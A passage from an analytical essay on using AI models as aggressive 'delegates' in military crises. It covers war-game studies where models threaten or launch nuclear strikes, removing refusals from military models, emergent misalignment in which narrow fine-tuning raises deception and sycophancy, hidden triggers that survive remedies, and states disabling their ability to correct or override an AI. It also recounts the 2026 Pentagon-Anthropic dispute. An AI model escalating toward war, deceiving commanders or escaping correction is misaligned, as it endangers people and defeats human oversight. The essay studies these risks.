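A rival that had seen only one of these tests could have concluded that GPT-5.2 was very cautious or extremely dangerous, depending on which one it saw. It therefore makes little sense to ask how hawkish a model is without specifying its instructions and the situation.

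### What changes a model's answer

Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, but Payne acknowledges that he can't separate their effect from the effect of the accompanying scenarios. In one scenario, the model read that whoever struck first would probably survive. Another described the overthrow of the government and included the line "all options must be considered". A deadline can also make aggression sensible for any player, since an opponent cannot retaliate after the last turn.

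A model's choices also depend on which country it advises. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because real states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

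Models often changed their answers when only the order of the choices changed. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. This randomness would not necessarily ruin a threat, because a rival can respond to a known chance of war. It is a bigger problem if that chance depends on instructions the rival cannot see.

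Touchent found that even the language of the instructions could matter. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in a scenario where its side was certain to win without a launch.

| Instructions | Launches |
|---|---|
| In English | 40% |
| In Japanese | 0% |
| In English, with an order to reason in English | 93% |
| In English, with an order to reason in Japanese | 37% |
| In Japanese, with an order to reason in Japanese | 7% |

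An instruction to reason in English, though unrelated to war, more than doubled the number of launches. If these rates applied in the earlier game of chicken, where 10% was the threshold for yielding, B should yield to the model under the third set of instructions but defy the same model under the last. B could not determine which set was in use by inspecting the model's weights, and the owner could switch between them in seconds.

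Mistral Large 3 and GPT-5.2 were more consistent than some other models, each launching at least 93% of the time in every scenario and language that Touchent tried. A state might therefore be able to build a hawkish model whose behaviour survives ordinary changes of wording. But GPT-5.2 was restrained in other tests, so consistency within one kind of scenario does not guarantee that a model will be hawkish in others.

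### Models compared with people

Jensen and colleagues cite research by Lamparth and others in which language models playing a war game between the United States and China could be more aggressive than national security experts. How aggressive the models were depended on the details of the scenario.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students who had taken part in classroom simulations. Three simulations were about international crises in the Arctic, the Middle East and Taiwan, and the fourth was about an American wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second, when both the models and the students chose more severe actions. The students were not experienced officials, so a model that chose differently was not necessarily reckless.

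The models' stated reasons were mostly about stability, coordination and reducing risk, even as their choices became more severe. A rival judging a military AI should therefore give more weight to its actions than to its stated reasons.

### Objections to the simulations

Critics can object that the models were only playing a game with nothing at stake, and that a game's wording can push models towards aggression. *Age of LLM* (2026), which describes a strategy game for language models, acknowledges this problem in its own instructions, which named nuclear and military victory in the opening sentence and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in a board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly.

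A language model advising a real government would also have nothing of its own to lose and would still be responding to text, so the lack of stakes in the experiments is a weaker objection than it first appears. But its instructions, documents and tools would differ from those in the experiments, and the evidence on wording suggests that its behaviour could differ too.

The models may also have been imitating Cold War history and fiction. Payne replies that they behaved differently from one another despite having the same briefings, and that these differences persisted whichever country they led. This is a good argument against the briefings explaining the differences between models. However, the briefings, or the books on nuclear strategy in the training data, could still explain what the models had in common, such as their readiness to make nuclear threats.

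The models' claims to be unpredictable seem to be at least partly imitations of their instructions. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it described its unpredictability as a deliberate strategy. But he had told whichever model led the second country that its leader was unpredictable and made decisions in a style that was "intuitive with bravado". Gemini used that phrase to describe itself, and Claude also wrote of its "unpredictable reputation" when it played the same leader.

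Payne also ran too few games to measure differences between models precisely, and his paper had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science reported on it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Newer models have since replaced all three that he tested, as well as the versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini in the other 2026 studies, so the results for particular models may already be out of date. The effects of scoring and wording are more likely to last, but researchers would have to check them on current models.

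### A fairer test of aggression

To test whether a model's aggression deters rivals, researchers would have to vary the aggression while keeping the model's abilities and the crisis the same. They could make several versions of one model that give different weights to the losses from war. Half of the rivals would see an accurate record of how their opponent had behaved in earlier crises, and the other half would see no record. The rivals, whether people or other models, should be free not to start a crisis.

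Suppose a rival can seize an island worth 30 to each side. If the owner's model fights back, each side loses 50 from the fighting and the rival keeps the island. A hawkish version of the model fights back 90% of the time and a cautious one 10% of the time. A rival that knows it faces the hawkish version expects to lose 15 by seizing the island (30 − 45), so it doesn't seize it. Against the cautious version it expects to gain 25. A rival that thinks the two versions are equally likely expects to gain 5, so it seizes the island whichever version it faces. The table shows the average result for the island's owner.

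| | Rival knows the model's disposition | Rival does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish version | 0 | −75 |
| Cautious version | −35 | −35 |

If the hawkish version does better only against rivals that know it is hawkish, that would suggest that its advantage comes from commitment, as in the proposed bargaining game with AI delegates. If it also does better against rivals that don't know, the scoring probably rewards aggression directly, as Payne's did. Rivals that know might also attack the hawkish version first, which would suggest that the crisis resembles a stag hunt.

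## Making an AI aggressive and removing its safeguards

The models in the simulated crises were ordinary commercial products. A government that wanted a more aggressive model could remove the refusals and other safeguards from one of these products, or train it to give less weight to the losses from war. A rival has reason to respond differently to these two changes, because removing safeguards expands what leaders can order the model to do, while training changes what the model itself would decide.

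### Who decides once the refusals are gone

An AI that refuses some orders can weaken a leader's threat, because the rival may hope that the AI will refuse to attack even if the leader orders it to. In the game of chicken, B should yield if it thinks A is more than 10% likely to stand firm. Suppose A's leader can act only through an AI that would refuse half of his orders to attack. The next table shows how likely A is to stand firm before and after its engineers remove the refusals.

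| Chance that the leader gives the order | A stands firm, with refusals | A stands firm, without refusals | What B should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 5% | Stand firm in both cases |
| 15% | 7.5% | 15% | Stand firm, then yield once the refusals are gone |
| 30% | 15% | 30% | Yield in both cases |

A can't be more likely to stand firm than its leader is to give the order. An obedient machine therefore makes a fairly resolute leader's threat as credible as his resolve allows, but a cautious leader's threat remains as doubtful as before.

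Armed forces may want to remove an AI's safeguards for practical reasons unrelated to rivals. According to *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), some models refused up to 98.2% of military queries, and removing refusals from one military model raised its answer rate by 66.5 percentage points while lowering its results on other military tasks by about 2% on average. Contractual limits on use, at issue in an American dispute in 2026, restrict what leaders can order without changing the AI's preferences.

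Removing a requirement for human approval has a different effect. It lets the machine attack without an order, but it doesn't change the machine's aims. If its developers trained it to be cautious, the rival may have less to fear than when a bold officer approved each attack.

A model can lack refusals without being malicious. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. They asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and looked for answers that showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The model scored 7%, because of bad answers on a few subjects, and showed no general ill will. The test did not measure willingness to fight, and a model that never learned to refuse may differ from one that lost its refusals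 later, but this is still the closest available evidence on what a model without refusals is like.

### How the two changes compare

| | Refusals removed | Aggressive aims |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to fight | The leader's own | The machine's, which exceeds the leader's |
| Obedience | The machine carries out any order | The machine commits the state only if it ignores an order to stand down, or never receives one |
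| What a rival must find out | How resolute the leader is | How the machine weighs losses, and whether anyone can restrain it |
| Reversibility | Matters little, since the leader can withhold the order | Easy reversal destroys the commitment |
| Main risk of accident | The machine obeys a mistaken or forged order | The machine attacks on weak evidence |

A government could both make a model aggressive and remove its safeguards, but if the model obeyed every order, its aggression would have no strategic effect, because the rival would again be judging the leader rather than the model.

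The accident risks also need different remedies. A government can guard against forged orders with better codes and communications, even if it has removed the refusals that might have caught them, but those precautions don't stop a machine from attacking too readily. Suppose a state that strikes early gains 50 if an attack is under way but loses 150 if there is none. A government that weighs gains and losses equally should strike only if it is more than 75% sure of an attack. An AI that gives losses only 0.4 times the weight of gains, as a leader with a bias of 2.5 in effect does, would strike once it was about 55% sure.

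Training might also distort how the AI reads the evidence. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on the choices that a depressed or paranoid person might make, and the models then interpreted threat and agency differently even in neutral situations. If hawkish training had a similar effect, the AI might put a 60% chance on an attack that an unbiased observer thought 40% likely. It would then strike even though the unbiased estimate fell short of its already lowered threshold for striking.

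Anyone able to question a model could count the requests it fails to refuse, but a rival would find aggressive aims much harder to detect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test for dispositions that a model shows only in narrow circumstances, including impulsivity and avoiding shutdown. The test involves training a small part of the model on examples of the behaviour. For all five dispositions tested, models that already had the hidden disposition began to show it across a wide range of circumstances sooner than comparison models without it. But an inspector would need a copy of the model that he could train and a similar model without the disposition. A rival would rarely have either unless the state supplied them.

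### Training a disposition to a chosen strength

In Jackson and Morelli's model, a state wants a delegate with a particular degree of bias, since too little wins smaller concessions and too much brings war. It is uncertain whether engineers could give an AI exactly that much bias. The best evidence comes from an attempt to do the reverse. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make models cautious about money and other resources, hoping that an AI with bad aims would then prefer a modest payment for cooperating to a risky rebellion.

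They too aimed at a number. Their target was an agent that values a change of *x* dollars in its wealth at

*u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−0.01*x*).

Such an agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. It should prefer a certain $40 to that gamble, but it should prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5. Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of this character and trained each model to behave as it would if shown the description. They used two of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Google's Gemma models.

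For each model, the table uses the version that did best on the standard test and shows how often it made the choice the target agent would make. In the standard test, the model chose from a menu of gambles with stated odds. The altered tests removed the menu, hid the decision inside a larger task, replaced the odds with words, or made the model act through a software tool.

| Model | Standard test, before training | Standard test, after | Altered tests, after |
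|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 77.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 75.0% |

Gemma-4-31B overshot the training target, but an inspector who used only the standard test would have thought that the training had worked very well. He would also have thought that it had barely affected Qwen3.8-27B. When Gemma-4-31B chose how much of a budget to risk, it risked nothing in all 64 cases, although the target was typically about 13%. In another test, it turned down all 64 gambles that the target agent would have accepted, whereas before training it had accepted every one.

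Small engineering choices made a large difference. Gemma-4-31B chose as intended 83% of the time when a character was described in statements about itself, and 56% of the time when the same character was described as procedures to follow. The Gemma models also changed little early in training and then sharply, so engineers who wanted a moderate disposition might easily stop too soon or too late.

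For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues trained a risk-seeking version of each model, which is closer to a hawk. After this training, Qwen3.8-27B endorsed risk-seeking 80% of the time on questions about its attitudes, up from 51%. Its choices changed much less, with the share of cautious choices falling from 29.5% to 23.1% in the standard test at medium stakes. A rival that relied on the model's stated attitudes would have overestimated the change. Risk-seeking is also only a rough substitute for hawkishness, since a hawk may dislike uncertainty but care little about the losses from war.

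### Whether trained aggression stays confined

A state might want an AI to be aggressive about one island and behave normally otherwise. Research published by Betley and colleagues in 2025 suggests this may be difficult. They trained GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour well beyond the subject of the training "emergent misalignment".

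Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and also found it in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained only on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when someone asked how to make money quickly. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

They also repeated the experiment on models without safety training, which helps to separate aggression from missing refusals. These models went wrong about as badly as the others when they learned from examples of bad advice, but went further wrong when they were rewarded for giving it. The safeguards may have limited the damage when models were trained with rewards. A government that removed a model's safeguards before making it aggressive might get more side effects than one that only made it aggressive.

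One explanation is that the training strengthens a pattern already in the model that corresponds to a villainous character. Wang and colleagues found such a pattern in GPT-4o. Strengthening it directly made the ordinary model misbehave, and suppressing it made the badly trained models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related patterns in four other models and traced them to stories about villains and domination in a large collection of web pages. Training on artificial questions and answers based on the content of those pages reliably caused misalignment, but training on the human-written pages themselves did not.

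If this explanation is right, the effect of hawkish training may depend on which character it brings out. A model that learned to act like a resolute but lawful officer might not become generally malicious, because its training examples would not be the work of a villain. These experiments trained models on flawed code and harmful or incorrect advice, so they show that narrow training can affect behavior more broadly, but not that training in military firmness would have the same effect.

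The spread is also uneven. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a model behaves worst on questions whose internal representations closely resemble those of its training examples. An AI trained to be aggressive over one island might therefore be almost as aggressive over a neighbouring island, less so over fishing rights, and unchanged when drafting a budget. Engineers cannot easily prevent the spread by adjusting how fast the model learns. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

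How far the effect goes depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on each of 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. Their score is the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible increase:

(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

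A model that deceived people 50% of the time before training and 75% afterwards would score 0.5. The next table gives the averages for four of the models.

| Model | All misbehaviour | Deception | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | Down 6.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | Up 3.8 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | Up 0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | None |

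The two Gemma models refused slightly more often after training but behaved worse, which is further evidence that refusals and aims can change separately. Models trained on good answers to the same questions hardly changed, so the harmful content, rather than the training itself, caused the effect.

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected. This might mean the problem is fading, but Domingues and colleagues suggest their training method may have reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design. They also trained each model only once on each set of examples and relied on other AI models to judge the answers. Some of Ministral-3-14B's apparent misbehaviour may have been incompetence, since the model also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability.

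Deception rose more than any other behavior in most of the sets of examples. This could matter more to a government than rudeness or bad advice, because a commander depends on a military AI's reports to know whether it has gone wrong. Ministral-3-14B also became much more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. A hawkish delegate with that flaw would be a poor commitment device, because a worried leader could talk it out of fighting.

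Even the training in caution had side effects. On average, it made all four of Dhoot and colleagues' models more likely to prefer immediate rewards to larger later ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, this preference rose from 33% to an average of 72%. About half of that rise may have been unrelated to caution, because training the model to act as the friendly keeper of a small town's mineral collection also raised the preference, to 53%. The risk-seeking training lowered the preference in three of the four models, so hawkish training doesn't necessarily make a model impatient.

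If aggression spreads from one island to every nearby dispute, a state loses the advantage that McManus found in limited madness.

### What imprecise training costs

A small error in training can turn a profitable delegate into a costly one. Adding such an error to Jackson and Morelli's fifth example shows this. An unbiased country 2 will pay up to 10 to avoid war, a machine with bias *B* demands 20 − 30/*B*, and war leaves each country with 90.

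Suppose country 1 aims to give its machine a bias of 2.5, but the bias is equally likely to turn out to be 2 or 3. The machine then demands either 5 or 10. If country 2 learns which machine it faces, it pays what that machine demands, even if that is 10. The citizens of country 1 end up with 105 or 110, an average of 107.5. An accurate machine would have given them 108, so the error lowers their average by only 0.5.

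Suppose country 2 cannot tell which machine it faces and makes a single offer. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 for certain. If it offers 5, a machine with a bias of 2 accepts and country 2 keeps 95, but a machine with a bias of 3 goes to war and country 2 is left with 90. That averages 92.5, so country 2 offers 5, and war follows half the time. Country 1's citizens get 105 in peace and 90 after a war, an average of 97.5. They would have had 100 with an unbiased delegate.

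The next table adds a smaller error and a higher target.

| Target | Actual bias, each equally likely | Citizens expect if the rival learns which | Citizens expect if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.4 or 2.6 | 108.0 | 108.5 |
| 2.5 | 2 or 3 | 107.5 | 97.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 or 3.5 | 99 | 99 |

With the smaller error, an uninformed rival does better to concede the roughly 8.5 that the more aggressive machine would demand than to offer 1 less and risk war. This holds only if the error is below about 0.14, or roughly 6% of the target. With larger errors, the machine is worth having for country 1 only if the rival has some chance of examining it, and that chance must be at least one in four when the actual bias is 2 or 3.

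A target of 3 would win the full 10 only if the training were perfect, and any overshoot leads to war. A machine with a bias of 3.5 would demand about 11.4, which is more than country 2 will concede even if it knows the machine's exact bias. Reducing the error to 0.1 would still leave country 1's citizens with just under 100. A government that doubts its engineers' precision should therefore set its target well below the highest bias its rival would tolerate.

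No one has measured an AI's political bias on this scale, so we don't know which row of the table is realistic. The overshoot in Gemma-4-31B suggests that an error of 6% would currently be hard to achieve.

### Correcting the machine or being bound by it

The obvious protection against bad training is an override. In the same example, an unbiased leader never wants war, so he would use the override to cancel the machine's decision to go to war. Country 2 would know this and pay nothing, leaving both countries with 100. Country 1's citizens would avoid the 2.5 that they lose on average when country 2 cannot identify the machine, but would give up the 7.5 that they gain when it can.

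Developers who want an AI to exercise cautious judgement usually also want to be able to correct it. Dhoot and colleagues gave the character they trained a trait that described its degree of risk aversion as "a setting rather than a fixed fact about me", which developers could change for a given task. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, went further and trained a single model whose users can choose how averse it should be to rare but severe harms, without retraining it. These methods make a model safer to use but less useful as a commitment, because a rival could refuse a military AI's demands and wait for its owner to make it less aggressive.

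To commit itself, the state would have to disable its own ability to adjust the AI. It could then not correct an AI whose bias came out at 3.5 instead of the intended 2.5, or whose aggression had spread from one island to a whole region. The ability to override the AI is more valuable when a government is less certain what its training will produce, so a less certain government gives up more by committing itself.

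It is also unclear how easily engineers can correct a model that has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully reversed the misalignment caused by flawed code. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first gave a similar result, but the quick recovery was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers. Without those differences, the models repeatedly went wrong and recovered. Domingues and colleagues also cite work by Dubiński and others in which common remedies only hid the problem, so that models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain triggers. Quick correction weakens a state's commitment, but a state that has made a mistake is worse off if correction is slow or superficial.

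A government might try to keep the power to correct the machine in peacetime and give it up only when a crisis begins, like Schelling's board of directors that cannot meet for several months. Engineers could then fix the faults they found in tests, but some faults may appear only in a real crisis, when the override is gone. Gemma-4-31B seemed accurate until the form of the question changed, and a war would differ from any test far more than those questions differed from one another. The rival could also wait until the crisis passed and the government could edit the machine again.

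Another possibility is an override reserved for technical faults, such as a false radar reading. The rival would then have to trust officials not to claim a fault when they had changed their minds. An outside inspector could control the override instead, but would have to decide within minutes whether the AI was malfunctioning or working as designed, which can look the same when the AI is hawkish.

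The case for binding a state to a hawkish AI is strongest when training produces the intended behavior and the rival can verify it, because the state then has little need to correct the AI. Current methods give little assurance of either condition.

### Measuring the spread and the error

Researchers could train four versions of one model for simulated crises: the original, one without refusals, one with aggressive aims in a single territorial dispute, and one with both changes. They would repeat the training many times and compare the aggressive versions with models trained on balanced decisions in the same disputes. Each version would then bargain over the original territory, a neighbouring territory and an unrelated matter such as fishing rights. The researchers would record the smallest concession it accepted, whether it reported its actions honestly and whether it obeyed an order to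 stand down.

The smallest concession would directly measure each version's bias. If repeated training produced biases within about 6% of the target, and the aggression did not spread to the fishing dispute, the objection that training is imprecise would be much weaker. If the results varied as much as those of the cautious models, a state that gave up its override would be taking a large risk.

A further test would add human rivals and a cautious human leader. In some games the leader could cancel the model's decisions, in others he could only correct the model between crises, and in the rest he could do neither. Removing the model's refusals should win no extra concessions from rivals who know that the leader is cautious, and giving it aggressive aims should win them only where he cannot cancel its decisions. If rivals conceded nearly as much when the leader could correct the model between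 crises as when he could do neither, a state could have much of the commitment and still repair its mistakes.

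## What governments have asked of military AI

Jackson and Morelli's model predicts that at least one of two rival countries will choose a hawkish delegate. If governments apply this reasoning to AI, some of them should be asking for AI that is less averse to war than their leaders are, and should want their rivals to know it. The fullest public record of a government's requests comes from the United States, where the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic spent much of 2026 arguing over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude.

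### The memo of January 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it use AI in important national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Its terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also reproduces much of the later correspondence.

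On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a board to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. One of the memo's seven main projects, Agent Network, was meant to develop AI agents to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

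Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This shows that he would tolerate AI that sometimes departed from its users' intentions, but not that he wanted it to be more hawkish than they were. A government that wanted a hawkish delegate would need to train it precisely, and would want to keep the same model in service long enough for rivals to learn how it behaves. Rivals have little chance to learn this if a force replaces its models every few months.

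### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and argued that the law had not caught up with what AI made possible. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

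The department objected to a supplier deciding how the military could use Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on 24 February and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

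Neither side argued for a more aggressive AI. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". Anthropic had refused to supply its AI for these uses. The dispute was therefore over whether a supplier could forbid by contract what the customer said it did not intend to do.

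### The designation and the two courts

Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. He wrote that decisions about how the country fights belonged to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered that it be designated a supply chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it.

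The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. Hegseth based it on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation, that its terms went beyond what the law requires, and that it had claimed an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He also complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In court he said the approval role referred to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions. Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic had never thought it should take part in operational decisions. Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract on the morning the letter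 arrived, saying "I think we are very close here".

The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | March: blocked the designation temporarily | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
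| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In March, Judge Rita Lin wrote that nothing in the statute supported the "Orwellian notion" behind the designation (SiliconANGLE, *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*, 2026). In August she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by acting to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticizing it. She also found that it had broken the procurement statute and denied the company a fair process, though she accepted that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked. Thayer (2026) defended the department for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a vital system reserves control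 over lawful military uses of it.

The appeals court was more sympathetic to that concern. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it found "ample support" for the designation. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those cases. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the company met the statute's definition of a supply chain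 risk.

Lin found that once the military has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The company therefore had no technical means of enforcing the limits on use in its contract. A contract with a software supplier would be unlikely to stop a president prepared to start a war, so a rival had little reason to feel safer because of the two exclusions, or more frightened once the Pentagon rejected them. Refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model could have made a difference, but they were separate from the usage terms.

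On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remained in force in the meantime.

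Michael had not softened his position either. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two exclusions over which the talks had failed. He added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", though it had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

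### The terms other companies accepted

Google and OpenAI updated their contracts so that the military could use their models on classified networks, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection later signed similar agreements, according to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI*. These companies may have kept some limits. The latest public version of OpenAI's contract bans using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for controlling autonomous weapons, much the same uses that Anthropic excludes. OpenAI has not published the whole contract, so outsiders cannot compare the two companies' terms closely.

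In September 2026 The Intercept published contract records it had sued the government to obtain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) used them to describe the military's close relations with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A second article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), reported that one document called for models with "minimal refusal rates".

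OpenAI denied having agreed to this. Its spokesman said that the document seemed to be an early draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that a Pentagon lawyer first confirmed the document as the contract and later withdrew the confirmation. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing on the document marked it as a draft. Even if OpenAI is right about the final contract, by its own account the department proposed the wording, so the document is still good evidence of what the department wanted. The document does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

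A model that refuses less is more obedient to its users, but that doesn't make it hawkish. The department's general purchasing, though, has shifted toward combat. Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), drawing on reporting by Wired, describes a scheme called Tradewinds, in which companies pitch AI products to the Pentagon in videos of up to five minutes. Late in the Biden administration, the Pentagon used the scheme to seek products that would promote a culture of responsible AI. In 2026 it sought technology to make forces more lethal and agents to help select targets. An agent that finds targets faster is more dangerous to an enemy once a war has begun, whether or not it makes war more likely.

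### Which motive the record shows

The best-documented motive is freedom of action. Hegseth, Trump and Michael all objected to a supplier's terms stricter than the law. Officials also had a related fear about Claude itself. According to Lawfare's summary of the government's case, they distrusted Anthropic and suspected that it had built undisclosed guardrails into its products. A commander who discovered such a guardrail during an operation would lose an option he was counting on.

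Speed was the main theme of the January memo, and the U.S. Navy's AI strategy similarly promised "faster, better decisions". But speed does not explain the fight with Anthropic very well, since removing a model already in use on classified networks meant spending months replacing it.

The government's wish for authority over its suppliers explains the fight better. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote in April that military authority and operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Lin's finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic also fits this motive. The government may well have been building a reputation for toughness, but among American companies.

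None of these documents or statements cites a need to convince rivals that American AI is more willing to fight. The closest is one line in the January memo about Project Grant, which was to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This might mean using AI to choose how to press a rival and to measure the response, but the line doesn't suggest handing the decision to the AI or making it aggressive. Other public statements are boasts about strength. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* promises "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". A rival could learn from this that American forces will be capable, but not when they would fight.

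The memo also refers to classified annexes, and officials may have had motives they never wrote down. But a hawkish delegate works as a commitment device only if the rival knows about it, so a government could hide its reasons for building one but would have to reveal the delegate itself. The Pentagon did not publicize its wish for fewer refusals, which became known because journalists went to court.

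A rival might still infer from the dispute that a government pushing so publicly for unrestricted AI is readier to use it. Katz's work on secret contracts suggests that terms adopted for other purposes can commit an agent as a side effect. But the rival would learn mostly about Trump and Hegseth, who both insisted that the decision to fight was theirs. Strategic delegation requires a leader to give that decision away.

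### Written limits on autonomy

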